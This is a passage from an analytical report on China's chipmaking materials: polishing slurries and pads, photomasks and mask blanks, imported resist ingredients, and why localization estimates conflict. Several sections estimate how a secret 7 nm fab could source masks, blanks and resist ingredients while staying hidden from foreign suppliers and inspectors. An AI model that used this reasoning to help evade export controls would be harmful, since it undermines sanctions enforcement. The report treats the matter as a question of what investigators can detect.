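| Tungsten | Turn a hard metal into a softer oxide, usually in acid with a strong oxidizer | Growing sales to existing customers, together with aluminium slurries |
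| Silicon oxide between transistors | Remove oxide without an oxidizer, often with cerium oxide particles that bond to it, and stop at the nitride below | Final stages of customer tests |
| Cobalt | Remove the metal gently, often in an alkaline liquid, because cobalt corrodes easily | – |

The acid in a tungsten slurry could pit cobalt, while a copper slurry might remove almost no tungsten. Some chipmakers use cobalt for the smallest contacts and wires, mainly below about 10 nm. Copper and barrier slurries are the largest group, at about 45 percent of the world slurry market by Fujifilm's estimate, and Dinglong has only recently entered that segment.

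### Anji's slurries

Anji, the Shanghai company that has supplied SMIC since at least 2016, had revenue of 2.50 billion yuan in 2025, up 36 percent. Yang and Xu (2026), analysts at the brokerage Ping An, report that slurry sales grew 32 percent and formulated wet chemicals 64 percent. If those two groups made up nearly all of Anji's sales, the growth rates imply that slurries brought in about 2.1 billion yuan. Revenue grew another 33 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to 724 million yuan, according to Anji's report for the quarter.

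Anji now has more than 10 percent of the world slurry market, according to *安集科技 (688019)* (2025), a broker's note. This is plausible because Anji's slurry sales of 2.1 billion yuan (about $290 million) would be almost 9 percent of the world market for slurries and pads combined, which the research vendor Market Growth Reports puts at about $3.4 billion in 2025. Anji's share of the market for slurries alone would be larger.

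The evidence on which nodes use Anji's slurries is weaker and dates from early 2019, when a customer was still testing its 14 nm slurry. Given Anji's growth since then, its slurries are probably in regular use in advanced processes, but its total revenue combines sales of copper slurries for 7 nm and 28 nm. Anji is also building up sales, technical support and manufacturing in Taiwan, probably because it expects steady orders there.

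### Dinglong's pads

Dinglong sold 1.09 billion yuan of polishing pads in 2025, up 52 percent, and 294 million yuan of slurries and cleaning fluids. In 2024 its pad sales were about 716 million yuan. Frost & Sullivan estimated China's pad market that year at roughly 2.3 billion yuan, which would give Dinglong a share of about 31 percent, or slightly less excluding its exports.

Dinglong describes its customers as China's mainstream fabs and says it is the first-choice pad supplier at some of them. This is a stronger claim than having passed a test, because a first-choice supplier has to deliver every month. It does not show which nodes the pads are used at, since a fab could buy most of its pads from Dinglong and keep a foreign pad for its most delicate steps. Dinglong says only that its hard pads are moving to more advanced nodes.

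### The foreign incumbents

Six companies made about 85 percent of the world's slurry sales in 2024. The main foreign suppliers include Entegris, which bought the American slurry maker CMC Materials in 2022, and the Japanese companies Fujimi and Resonac. The long-standing leader in pads is DuPont's former electronics business, which became a separate American company, Qnity, in November 2025.

The foreign companies have decades of records on how their products behave with particular films and machines. Anji has become a large competitor in slurries, and Dinglong has become one in pads within China. Both make some of their own abrasives, but Chinese slurry and pad makers still import some particles and polymers. The foreign companies' lead is probably largest in slurries for the newest films, where Chinese suppliers have had few production lines to practise on.

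### Why these materials moved faster than photoresist

Liao credits much of the progress in wet chemicals to China's large basic chemical industry. That explains sulfuric and phosphoric acid well, since a company with cheap ingredients and large plants mainly had to learn to purify the acids. It is a weaker explanation for photoresist, because China still relies on imported photo-initiators despite the size of its chemical industry.

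Ease of testing probably matters more. A laboratory can measure most of the properties a fab needs in a plain acid before the fab risks a wafer. Slurries and pads need more trials, but a supplier can run many of them itself with a polishing machine and blank wafers. Dinglong has its own laboratory for this. It also has one for photoresist, but testing an immersion resist properly requires an immersion scanner, which costs far more than a polisher and is hard for Chinese companies to buy.

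Newcomers also have more places to start in polishing. Liao notes that suppliers can gain experience in memory, older chips, power devices and packaging before they attempt advanced logic. Suppliers adjust each slurry together with the fab that will use it, so having engineers nearby helps.

Price is a weak explanation for the switch to Chinese pads. Dinglong sold just over 40,000 pads in its best month of 2025, so it probably sold fewer than half a million that year, at an average price of at least 2,200 yuan. If a pad polishes 500 wafers, it costs about 4 yuan per wafer. A 20 percent discount would save less than 1 yuan per wafer, while a one-percentage-point fall in yield at YMTC would cost about 870 yuan.

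Fear of losing American supplies gave Chinese fabs a more urgent reason to devote wafers and engineers' time to working with a local pad maker than with a local photoresist maker. US companies lead in pads and are strong in slurries, and since October 2022 they have needed licences to supply China's advanced fabs. Most advanced photoresist comes from Japan, which has not imposed a similar rule. This fear doesn't explain Anji's early orders from SMIC and YMTC, which came before either fab was on the Entity List.

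Dinglong is a useful comparison because it sells both pads and photoresist, often to the same kinds of customer. It entered advanced photoresist in May 2022. By the end of 2025 it was working on more than 30 resists and had sent more than 20 to customers, but only three were in stable volume supply, and the photoresist business was still losing money. Photoresist trails pads partly because Dinglong began work on pads roughly a decade earlier.

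A secret 7 nm fab could probably get its bulk acids and most of its pads inside China. If it started 10,000 wafers a month and polished each one 30 times, it would need about 600 pads a month, just over 1 percent of the capacity of Dinglong's Wuhan plant. Foreign suppliers might never see those orders. The acids would be harder to hide physically, because the fab would need 400 tonnes a month, or about 20 tanker loads, and would also have to treat or remove the waste.

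## Photomasks and mask blanks

A fab that consumes 400 tonnes of acids and other liquids a month could produce one AI chip design for years with roughly a hundred photomasks and a few replacements, because it uses the same masks on every wafer. SMIC most likely makes the masks for its most advanced chips itself, but the high-grade mask blanks, the plates from which masks are made, come mostly from Japan.

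### How a mask is made

A mask blank is a very flat square plate of synthetic quartz about 15 cm across. Its maker coats it with a film that blocks light, usually chromium, and a layer of photoresist. Before writing the pattern, the mask maker uses a computer to add small shapes at the design's corners and line ends to compensate for blurring in the scanner. The scanner shrinks the image by a factor of four or five. At fourfold reduction, a 40 nm line on the wafer is 160 nm wide on the mask.

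A laser or electron beam then draws the pattern into the resist. Lasers are faster, but electron beams draw finer lines. Drawing one mask takes from tens of minutes to more than ten hours, according to *审核问询函的回复* (Longtu, 2026), a Shenzhen mask maker's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned share sale. Longtu expects a laser writer to produce 800 masks a month and each electron-beam writer 170 to 230.

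The maker develops the resist and etches away the uncovered film. Every spot on the simplest masks, called binary masks, either blocks light or lets it through. Binary masks work poorly below about 130 nm, where light from neighbouring openings overlaps and blurs the image. A phase-shift mask reduces the blur with a layer of molybdenum silicide, which lets through about 6 percent of the light but delays it by half a wavelength. At the edge of an opening, the delayed light cancels some of the stray light, so the edge prints more sharply. The maker has to coat, write and etch the plate a second time to pattern both films.

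Any flaw left in the pattern can print on every wafer. The maker therefore compares an image of the mask with the design file, then removes surplus film or adds missing film with a laser, ion beam or electron beam. Inspection is expensive. Longtu has budgeted 528 million yuan for six defect-inspection machines on its next production line, compared with 340 million for four mask writers.

Finally, the maker glues on a frame that holds a thin transparent membrane, the pellicle, over the pattern. Dust that lands on the pellicle is too far out of focus to print. The glue and frame can bend the plate slightly, which matters when the patterns from dozens of masks have to line up on the same wafer.

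### Counting the masks for a 7 nm chip

An immersion scanner can print repeating lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. To get lines 40 nm apart without EUV, a fab can split the layer between two masks, each carrying every other line. Lines 27 nm apart need three masks, and lines 20 nm apart need four.

The masks also have to line up. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

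Self-aligned patterning, which uses thin films on the sides of printed lines as a finer pattern, avoids this problem for regular lines. One round doubles the number of lines and two rounds quadruple it. However, the films form closed loops around the original lines, so the fab has to use further exposures to cut the loops into separate lines. If the cuts are too close together for one mask, the fab needs two or more cut masks.

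The table gives an invented example of a chip with 50 patterned layers. A fab that could print each layer in one exposure, using EUV for the finest, would need 50 masks.

| How the fab prints the layer | Masks per layer | 7 nm without EUV | 5 nm without EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 1 | 35 layers, 35 masks | 30 layers, 30 masks |
| Split in two | 2 | 8 layers, 16 masks | 6 layers, 12 masks |
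| Split in three | 3 | 4 layers, 12 masks | 4 layers, 12 masks |
| Split in four | 4 | – | 4 layers, 16 masks |
| Self-aligned, two cut masks | 3 | 3 layers, 9 masks | – |
| Self-aligned, three cut masks | 4 | – | 6 layers, 24 masks |
| Total | | 50 layers, 72 masks | 50 layers, 94 masks |

In this example, making the chip without EUV takes 22 more masks at 7 nm and 44 more at 5 nm. Real chips differ in their number of layers and in how the fab divides them, but they also need more masks without EUV.

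Masks are a modest part of the extra cost. Guanshi (2026), another Chinese mask maker, forecasts in its reply to the exchange, *审核问询函的回复（修订稿）*, that its phase-shift masks for immersion scanners at 55 to 28 nm will sell for an average of 260,000 yuan each. At that price, 22 more masks would cost 5.7 million yuan, or 57 yuan per wafer over 100,000 wafers. Masks for 7 nm would cost more, but the additional exposures and etching steps on every wafer would probably cost the fab more than the masks, because each step takes time and can lower the yield.

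Writing the masks would not take long either. At 230 masks a month, one electron-beam writer could finish a set of 72 in just over nine days. Denser 7 nm patterns would take longer, but a small mask shop could still supply a fab that made only a few designs.

### Masks made inside fabs

Fabs' own mask shops account for about 65 percent of the world photomask market, according to SEMI figures that Guanshi cites. The rest belongs to merchant makers, which sell masks to other companies. Leading chipmakers make their most advanced masks in-house because these masks are hard to make and reveal details of the process. According to Guanshi, SMIC mainly makes its own masks for processes below 28 nm. For older processes, SMIC has begun buying from merchant makers.

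Guanshi does not give the smallest node that SMIC's mask shop can handle. Longtu reports that in mainland China, only a very few leading fabs and no independent mask makers can so far make masks for nodes below 28 nm. SMIC has reportedly shipped 7 nm chips, so it most likely made the masks for them itself.

### Chinese merchant makers

The independent Chinese makers are much further behind, and some of their stated nodes refer to equipment or plans rather than regular sales.

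| Company | Most advanced node documented | Work on finer nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Guanshi | 65 nm, with very small sales | 55 nm in customer tests; 40 nm line running; 28 nm tools being set up |
| Longtu | 90 nm in production | 65 nm samples with customers; 40–28 nm line planned |
| Wuxi Disi | 90 nm | 40 nm line opened in July 2024; 55 and 40 nm processes in development |
| Newway | 130 nm | Building up 40 nm capability |

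The entries for Wuxi Disi, a subsidiary of the chipmaker China Resources Microelectronics, and for Newway come from Guanshi's survey of its competitors.

Guanshi says some of its 65 nm masks are in mass production, but its sales suggest they are not. By the end of February 2026 it had sold 21.9 million yuan of masks, including less than 1 million yuan at 65 nm and below. Its 65 nm phase-shift masks for ArF scanners had brought in 59,600 yuan, less than a third of the 210,000 yuan it expects to charge for one ArF phase-shift mask. Guanshi delivered half-finished masks to some early customers, which may explain part of the difference.

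Longtu's statements about its progress are also inconsistent. In the same reply, it says that it has the production equipment for 40 nm in place and that its existing equipment can go no further than 65 nm. It has not yet made any 40 or 28 nm samples because the machines for those nodes have not arrived.

New mask shops depend on foreign tools as well as foreign blanks. Longtu buys electron-beam writers from Japan's NuFlare and JEOL and inspection machines from America's KLA. Delivery of a writer takes 12 to 18 months. By the end of 2025, Guanshi had received all 31 imported machines it had ordered, worth 1.2 billion yuan. New export controls could therefore limit its expansion and its supply of spare parts, but would not remove its existing capacity.

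Guanshi and Longtu disagree about how quickly fabs will accept the new masks. Guanshi expects customers to take six to nine months to approve masks at any node down to 28 nm, while Longtu expects 18 to 24 months or more for masks at 40 to 28 nm. Both companies were trying to raise money, and each estimate supported its company's case. Guanshi argued that orders would soon follow, and Longtu argued for starting work early. Longtu's estimate seems safer for a supplier's first masks at a new node, since even Guanshi acknowledges that more advanced masks face longer tests.

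### Foreign-owned mask plants in China

Photronics, an American company, runs a chip-mask plant in Xiamen with Japan's Dai Nippon Printing (DNP). Longtu says Photronics, DNP and Japan's Tekscend have a near-monopoly on merchant masks at 40 to 28 nm in China. Guanshi says all three produce masks for 5 and 3 nm, but this refers to their worldwide operations and doesn't show that the Xiamen plant has the machines for those nodes. The safest documented range for what foreign makers sell in China is 40 to 28 nm.

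A secret fab would run a considerable risk of exposure by ordering from a plant like this, because the plant's staff would have the full pattern of each layer and could tell that a set of more than 70 masks was for an advanced chip. Photronics would also need a licence under the US end-use clause to supply such a fab knowingly. A fab with its own mask shop avoids both problems.

Guanshi cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese makers supply about 10 percent of China's chip masks and 3 percent of the high-end ones. These figures probably leave out masks that fabs make for themselves. If they included SMIC's mask shop, the high-end share should be much larger.

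### Why blanks are the weaker link

SMIC's mask shop reduces China's need for foreign masks but not for foreign blanks. A blank for an advanced mask has to be flat, uniformly coated and almost free of defects before a mask shop writes a pattern on it. Longtu requires a plate flat to within 0.5 micrometres for 40 to 28 nm masks, compared with 2 micrometres for nodes above 350 nm.

The phase-shift film is difficult because its thickness determines how far it delays the light. For 193 nm light and a film with a refractive index of about 2.4, a delay of half a wavelength requires a thickness of

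193 ÷ (2 × (2.4 − 1)) ≈ 69 nm.

A 1 percent error in the film's thickness, or 0.7 nm, changes the 180-degree phase delay by about 1.8 degrees. The maker has to keep the thickness consistent across each plate and between plates, while keeping the film's transparency near 6 percent.

Longtu buys its blanks mainly from the Japanese companies Hoya and Shin-Etsu, and its pellicles from Shin-Etsu and Mitsui. *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material* (Tang, 2025) reports that almost all high-end ArF blanks in China come from Japan. Hoya also leads in EUV blanks, according to Digital Today, and the Japanese glassmaker AGC is another important supplier. AGC's position matters less to Chinese fabs for now because they have no EUV scanners.

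South Korea is the most likely alternative to Japan. Guanshi buys its blanks and pellicles from suppliers in both countries, and Samsung has been evaluating EUV blanks from the Korean company SNS Tech. China might therefore still have a partial substitute after a Japanese ban, unless South Korea joined the ban.

Chinese companies have started with easier, lower-grade blanks, which Shanghai Chuanxin and Changsha Shaoguang already supply to Longtu. Longtu treats the two companies as possible future replacements for its Japanese suppliers, which suggests that their blanks cannot yet match the Japanese ones at advanced nodes.

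### The purchase of SK Enpulse's blank business

Another Chinese company entered the mask blank business through an acquisition. Fusion New Material, a Changzhou company that mainly makes conductive pastes for solar cells, agreed in September 2025 to buy the blank business of SK Enpulse, a subsidiary of the South Korean materials group SKC, for 68 billion won ($49 million, or about 350 million yuan).

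Disclosures from both sides confirm the deal. Fusion's shareholder meeting papers, *2025年年度股东会会议资料* (2026), record that the board considered the purchase agreement on 9 September 2025 and set out plans to integrate the Korean business. SKC lists the blank business among those it has sold. According to GMT8 Press' *Aggregate Materials* (2026), Fusion announced on 31 March 2026 that the transfer conditions had been met and that it had paid 298 million yuan, less than the agreed price. The acquired company, Lumina Mask, was still waiting for the transfer of 29 US patent applications.

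The purchase gives Fusion working recipes and some approved products. Tang reports that fabs and independent customers in South Korea, mainland China and Taiwan have validated the blanks, and that the business has begun mass production. The business was tiny in 2024, with revenue of 4.3 million yuan and an operating loss of 5.1 million. If its blanks sold for an average of 5,000 yuan, it sold only 860 that year. Fusion has not published which process nodes the blanks are good enough for, so it is unclear whether any could be used in masks for 7 nm chips.

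The plant is in South Korea, so its blanks still have to cross a border to reach China, like the precursors from Yoke's Korean plant. But Fusion reportedly plans a second production base in Shanghai and has ordered the first equipment for it.

### What a ban on high-grade DUV blanks would stop

No government appears to have imposed such a ban, and Longtu reports that its suppliers can meet its planned needs. If Japan and South Korea stopped sales, Chinese fabs could keep making chips for which they already had masks. They would have trouble getting masks for new designs and for corrections to old ones, and eventually replacing worn masks. Light and chemical residues can leave a haze on a mask, and each cleaning slightly changes the width of its lines and the properties of its phase-shift film.

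How long new designs could continue after a ban would depend on the stock of blanks and who had priority for them. Suppose a mask shop uses 300 high-grade blanks a month and has 1,800 in stock, enough for six months of normal orders. If it reserved them for AI chips and used 100 for each set of 72 masks, to allow for rejects and occasional replacements, the stock would cover 18 designs. A ban could therefore disrupt ordinary chip designers within months but leave a small AI programme unaffected for years.

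Storing blanks would be a minor obstacle. Advanced blanks usually arrive coated with chemically amplified resist, which deteriorates within months, but the films and quartz beneath the resist last much longer. A mask shop could strip off the old resist and apply a fresh coat. Longtu already coats plates itself between the first and second rounds of writing.

The small quantities would also make blanks hard for inspectors to track. One plate weighs about 320 grams, so the 100 blanks for a secret chip design would weigh only 32 kilograms without packaging. Hoya or Shin-Etsu might notice a new customer asking for high-grade blanks, but an existing mask shop could set aside 100 from its regular deliveries.

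## Imported raw materials beneath domestic products

A mask blank coated in Changsha can be made from Japanese quartz, and a photoresist mixed in Fujian can contain imported resin. Most localization rates would count both products as Chinese. But if foreign suppliers stopped selling the quartz or the resin, the Chinese producers that use it would have to stop production once their stocks ran out, unless they had found another source.

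### What goes into one resist

Hengkun, the Xiamen company that makes resists and the coatings beneath them, went public in Shanghai in November 2025 with backing from a fund tied to YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China Photoresist Maker Hengkun Goes Public on STAR Market with YMTC-Tied Fund* (2025). Before the listing, the stock exchange asked how far Hengkun's products depended on imports. The company's reply, *审核问询函回复* (Hengkun, 2025), traces their ingredients in unusual detail.

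Its ArF resists contain 8 to 12 ingredients and its KrF resists 5 to 15. Most of the liquid is solvent. The resin is made from monomers, small molecules that a chemical maker links into long chains. Mixing and filtering remove little dissolved metal, so each ingredient has to be very pure when it arrives.

| Ingredient | Foreign makers include | Chinese supply | If imports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
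| Monomers | Osaka Organic Chemical, Daicel (Japan) | Xuzhou B&C makes them | Chinese resin makers without a local source would run out next |
| Resin | Maruzen Petrochemical, Mitsubishi Chemical (Japan) | Hengkun makes its own for ArF but imports it for KrF and i-line; Red Avenue makes some for KrF | The resist maker would need a new resin, and the fab would have to test the resist again |
| Acid generator | Toyo Gosei, Fujifilm (Japan) | Xuzhou B&C makes some; Hengkun mainly imports | A substitute could change the exposure dose and blur the pattern |
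| Solvent | KH Neochem (Japan), Dow (United States) | Large industrial production; several companies purify it | Probably the easiest to replace |

There seem to be no reliable published figures for China's share of each ingredient. Founder reports only that most raw materials for resists still come from abroad. It attributes this to the slow early growth of Chinese resist makers, which left chemical companies with little reason to develop the ingredients. That is plausible, because a resin maker needs a resist maker to test its product, and the resist maker in turn needs a fab.

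Hengkun was more self-reliant in ArF resin than in the older KrF type. But its ArF sales were small, so it had not yet had to make enough of its own resin to supply a large fab. For KrF, it had acquired the technology to make the resin and was working with Chinese suppliers. For i-line, it had hired a foreign company to develop a resin.

A single imported resin, used in spin-on carbon, accounted for 47 percent of Hengkun's spending on raw and auxiliary materials in 2024, and Hengkun bought it from only one supplier. The company aims to keep three months of resin in stock, and a new order takes two to three months to arrive. If customers took even one year to approve a changed resin, a sudden cutoff would leave Hengkun without an approved product for about nine months.

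A supplier could also slow Hengkun's product development without stopping deliveries. Chinese resist makers often need help from foreign ingredient suppliers to develop a new product, and Hengkun warned the exchange that development becomes less certain if those suppliers don't cooperate.

Other Chinese companies say they make their own resin. Red Avenue reports stable volume production of a KrF resist that uses its resin. According to Tom's Hardware, Dinglong claims a fully localized process for its KrF and ArF resists, from monomer and resin to finished product. These are the companies' own claims, and a localized process may still use an imported additive or acid generator. But given these claims, it isn't safe to assume that every Chinese resist depends on Japanese resin.

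### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's resin platform

In May 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced that it could make KrF resin consistently with an automated system. It had worked with Xiamen University, Suzhou National Laboratory and other partners.

KrF resin is hard to make consistently because its polymer chains vary in length. Longer chains usually dissolve more slowly in developer, so a batch with a different average length can print lines of a different width. If the resin's glass transition temperature, at which it begins to soften, is too low, acid spreads further during the bake.

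The system uses an AI model to plan an experiment, choose the reaction conditions and predict the result. It then runs several reactors automatically and uses the measurements to plan the next round. Dou (2026), in *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material to Reduce China’s Reliance*, explains that automation also keeps out oxygen, water and metal that people can introduce when handling the chemicals.

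The team completed several rounds of synthesis and testing, and consistency between batches improved significantly, according to TrendForce's *Joint Team Led by Shanghai AI Lab Cracks Stable Production Challenge* (2026). Global Times reports progress on chain length and glass transition temperature, and says the resin met all its main targets. None of the three reports gives the targets, the measurements or the batch size. A method that works in small automated reactors may be hard to repeat in a production vessel, where heat and ingredients spread less evenly.

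Hengkun adapted the resin for use in a photoresist, but customers had not yet validated the photoresist. If validation began in mid-2026 and took the two to three years that Red Avenue describes, regular orders would start between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The platform may shorten the search for a good resin, but fabs would still need time to test the photoresist. The platform also does not settle who would supply the monomers.

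### What the other materials rest on

Polishing slurries need colloidal silica, tiny silica particles suspended in water. For the purest grades, makers grow the particles from a purified silicon compound, because cheaper silica made from sodium silicate contains too much sodium. The Japanese company Fuso Chemical is the leading supplier of high-purity colloidal silica. Anji and Dinglong make some of their own abrasives, which reduces the supply risk, but a slurry maker can't simply swap one silica for another, because particles of a slightly different size or shape may scratch the wafer or polish it at a different speed.

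Wafer makers melt electronic-grade polysilicon to make silicon wafers. China dominates polysilicon for solar panels, but solar cells tolerate far more boron and phosphorus than chips do. The main suppliers of the purer grade include Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan. China also has producers of the purer grade, which can build on its solar industry's equipment and experience.

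The quartz crucible that holds the melt has to be very pure too, because its impurities get into the crystal and bubbles in its wall can release particles that ruin the crystal. Much of the best natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks and wafer production continued, probably because companies along the supply chain had stocks. A cutoff lasting years would be much harder to withstand.

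Mask blanks use synthetic quartz, which manufacturers make by burning a purified silicon compound in a flame. This avoids the impurities found in mined quartz. Shin-Etsu is a leading producer of synthetic quartz and also sells finished blanks. A Chinese company that learned to coat blanks could therefore still depend on a rival for the quartz plates.

Some metals and gases used in chipmaking begin as ordinary commodities. China imports tantalum ore, largely from Africa and Brazil, and refines it for sputtering targets and other uses. It also imports most of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers during etching. A Chinese gas company that purifies and bottles imported helium sells a domestic product made entirely from a foreign raw material.

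Hengkun's TEOS, a liquid that fabs use to deposit silicon oxide, is a similar case. The company buys TEOS that is less than 99.99 percent pure and distils it to about 99.9999999 percent. From 2022 to 2024 it imported all of this feedstock. The South Korean company Soulbrain licensed the process to Hengkun and barred it from selling the product to Samsung or SK Hynix. The dependency on imported feedstock is probably easier to remove than the one on resin, because the feedstock is a standard industrial chemical and Hengkun was already in contact with Chinese suppliers.

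### Filters, valves and bottles

Factories that make resists and other chip chemicals also need filters to remove particles, gels and metal ions. Entegris and Pall, both American, are major suppliers. The filters never become part of the product, so an analyst who checks only its ingredients will miss them.

Hengkun treats filters as a bigger supply risk than resin, judging by how much it stores:

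| Item | Time from order to delivery | Target stock |
|---|---|---|
| Resin | 2–3 months | 3 months |
| TEOS feedstock | 5–6 months | 6 months |
| Gallon bottles | More than 4 months | 1 year |
| Filters | More than 6 months | 2 years |

At the end of 2024, Hengkun held 39.4 million yuan of filters, more than twice the value of the resin it held. It blamed "international factors" for temporary shortages of filters and cylinder valves. Filters keep much longer than most chemicals, so a large stock is practical. With such a stock, a filter embargo might not affect the supply of Chinese resist for two years.

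### Taking imported content out of a 60 percent share

A localization rate can be adjusted by deducting the value of imported ingredients. Suppose Chinese companies supply 60 percent of the country's TEOS by value, and they all have the same costs as Hengkun did in 2024. Each kilogram cost Hengkun 138.31 yuan to make and deliver, including 56.56 yuan of direct materials. Its gross margin was −1.56 percent, so the selling price was

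138.31 ÷ 1.0156 ≈ 136.2 yuan.

If all the direct materials were imported feedstock, the imported content was

56.56 ÷ 136.2 ≈ 42 percent,

and the adjusted domestic share is

60 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 35 percent.

The same adjustment should apply to foreign products with Chinese ingredients. If the other 40 percent of the market consisted of imports with 10 percent Chinese content, this content would add 4 points and bring the domestic share to 39 percent.

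How much TEOS China could make after an embargo depends on how much of its output uses Chinese feedstock, which neither the 35 nor the 39 percent figure measures. If every Chinese producer needed foreign feedstock, production would fall to zero once stocks ran out. If half of their output used Chinese feedstock, they could still supply 30 percent of the market. Losing a cheap ingredient can stop production as completely as losing an expensive one, so deducting the ingredient's price understates the risk.

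The adjusted share can also change when dependence on imports does not. In 2022 Hengkun used less than 2 percent of its TEOS capacity, so labour and factory costs per kilogram were very high, and materials made up only 6 percent of the total cost. By 2024 it was using 46 percent of capacity, and materials made up 41 percent. Measured against cost, the adjusted share in the example would have fallen from 56 to 35 percent because Hengkun had become more efficient, even though it depended on foreign feedstock just as much in both years.

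### Foreign dependence on China

China also exports some raw materials. Xuzhou B&C has sold ingredients to the Japanese resist maker JSR since 2012. TrendForce relays a claim that B&C is JSR's only non-Japanese supplier, though that may apply only to certain ingredients. Some of B&C's chemicals could return to China inside Japanese resist, and trade statistics would count the whole bottle as an import.

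Japanese makers of high-purity hydrofluoric acid buy much of their crude acid from China and purify it, as Hengkun does with foreign TEOS. China also dominates the supply of gallium, tungsten and rare earths, including the cerium in many polishing slurries.

This gives Beijing a way to retaliate, as it did with rare earths in January 2026. But rare earths such as cerium can't substitute for ArF resin. DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance* describes a growing risk that shortages of critical materials could severely restrict China's advanced production as China and Japan exchange trade measures. The threat of retaliation may make a Japanese embargo less likely, but it would do little to help a Chinese fab if Japan imposed one anyway.

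Some shared dependencies lie even further upstream. In March 2026 the crisis in Iran reduced supplies of naphtha, an oil product. Chemical plants use naphtha to make ethylene, which is used in resist production. A South Korean industry official said the chip industry had not yet felt a serious effect. An investigator would learn nothing about a particular fab from naphtha shipments, because nearly all naphtha goes into fuel, plastics and other bulk chemicals.

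### How long the imports stay visible

When a fab switches to a Chinese resist, foreign sales records no longer show the fab as a customer. They may still show its resist maker buying resin, but that is much weaker evidence, since the resist maker could be supplying dozens of fabs. If the resist maker buys through a trader, the records may not show the resist maker either. Hengkun, for example, buys resin and other ingredients through a trading company that represents several manufacturers.

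The quantities are also small. Take again the 7 nm fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and uses about 8 tonnes of immersion ArF resist a year. If 5 percent of that is resin, and the resist contains a tenth as much acid generator as resin, the fab needs:

8,000 kg × 0.05 = 400 kg of resin

400 kg × 0.10 = 40 kg of acid generator

A year's supply of both would fit in a delivery van. The same fab's wafers would require about 30 tonnes of polysilicon, assuming half of it is lost during wafer making. That amount is easier to notice, but polysilicon keeps for many years in clean packaging, so a wafer maker could buy it long in advance.

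Resist ingredients do not keep as long. Hengkun writes off the full value of chemicals after two years, but this is an accounting rule rather than a firm expiry date. In early 2023 it tested a batch of materials it had written off, found them usable and put them into production. A stock of well-chosen dry ingredients could therefore last two years or more, much longer than finished resist.

KrF resin imports will probably remain visible for at least two or three years at companies that have no approved Chinese alternative. ArF resin imports could disappear sooner because Hengkun already makes its own resin, though its acid generators may still come from abroad. High-purity quartz and electronic-grade polysilicon could remain traceable for longer, but only as purchases by large wafer makers.

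A buyer could shorten any of these periods by stockpiling. If a resist maker bought two years' supply of resin in one order, foreign records would show one large purchase and then nothing. If a Chinese resin passed its tests during those two years, the imports would never resume.

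## Why estimates of self-sufficiency conflict

Published localization rates disagree even before anyone deducts imported ingredients. For KrF resist alone, they range from 3 percent to more than 40 percent. Many of these figures measure different things, and some are old.

### The published figures

The most cited self-sufficiency rates for photoresist come from the China Electronics Materials Industry Association (CEMIA). Founder quotes them as 20 to 25 percent for g-line and i-line resist, about 3 percent for KrF and less than 1 percent for ArF. Báo Mới dates the KrF and ArF figures to 2025. Liu Weixin, a CEMIA official, surveyed most of the other materials for 2018 in 中国电子报 (2019), an electronics industry newspaper. 中国电子报 (2021) printed CEMIA's wafer figures for 2020. The brokerage Zheshang Securities (2022) groups all classes of chip resist together and reports that Japan and the United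 States meet 90 percent of demand.

| Material | Figure | Year | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line resist | 20–25% | About 2025 | CEMIA, cited by Founder | Share of Chinese demand |
| KrF resist | About 3% | 2025 | CEMIA, cited by Báo Mới | Share of Chinese demand |
| KrF resist | About 5% | Reported in 2025 | Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce | Share of Chinese demand; no survey named |
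| KrF resist | Over 40% | – | Claim about Red Avenue | Probably one company's share of Chinese makers' sales |
| ArF resist | Under 1% | 2025 | CEMIA, cited by Báo Mới | Share of Chinese demand |
| All chip resists | At most 10% | 2022 | Zheshang | What remains after Japanese and US imports |
| All resists | About 10% | 2024 | Anue, cited by TrendForce | Localization rate; types of resist not specified |
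| 300 mm wafers | Almost 0% | 2018 | Liu, in 中国电子报 | Share of Chinese demand |
| 300 mm wafers | 12% | 2018 | Khan and colleagues | Supply to Chinese-headquartered fabs, calculated from capacity |
| All silicon wafers | Under 8% | 2020 | CEMIA, in 中国电子报 | Share of the world market |
| 300 mm wafers | About 50% | 2025 | Bernstein | Share of Chinese demand |
| Dichlorosilane | 24–31% | 2024 | Calculated from the commerce ministry's ruling | One gas; the lower figure leaves out gas not sold in China |
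| Some specialty gases | Up to 60% | – | Haohua | One company's share of the Chinese market |
| Wet chemicals | About 9% | 2024 | Sinophorus | One company's sales by weight, including exports |
| Polishing slurries | Over 10% | 2025 | Broker's note on Anji | One company's share of the world market |
| Targets for 300 mm wafers | About 18% | 2018 | Liu, in 中国电子报 | Share of Chinese demand |

No single figure for self-sufficiency in materials seems as well established as the 35 percent for equipment in 2025. *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) takes the equipment figure from the national chip industry association.

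A share of the world market can look much smaller than the localization rate it implies. China buys about 21 percent of the world's chip materials. If it buys the same share of slurry, and Anji sold everything at home, then Anji's 10 percent of the world market would be

10 ÷ 21 ≈ 48 percent of Chinese demand.

Anji also sells to TSMC, so its real share is lower, but it is probably well above 10 percent.

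### One market, eight rates

Suppose fabs in China use 1,000 tonnes of photoresist a year. Of this, 800 tonnes are older types that cost 1 million yuan a tonne, and 200 tonnes are advanced types that cost 6 million. Chinese companies sell these fabs 296 tonnes of the older resists and 4 tonnes of the advanced ones. An analyst could calculate any of the following rates.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Rate |
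|---|---|---|
| Volume | 300 ÷ 1,000 tonnes | 30% |
| Value | 320 ÷ 2,000 million yuan | 16% |
| Advanced nodes only | 4 ÷ 200 tonnes | 2% |
| Display resist as well (demand of 4,000 tonnes, Chinese sales of 2,700) | 3,000 ÷ 5,000 tonnes | 60% |
| Chinese-owned fabs only (foreign-owned fabs use 250 tonnes, none of it Chinese) | 300 ÷ 750 tonnes | 40% |
| All resist made in China, including 150 tonnes from foreign-owned plants | 450 ÷ 1,000 tonnes | 45% |
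| Uses for which fabs have approved a Chinese resist | 500 ÷ 1,000 tonnes | 50% |
| Capacity of Chinese companies | 900 ÷ 1,000 tonnes | 90% |

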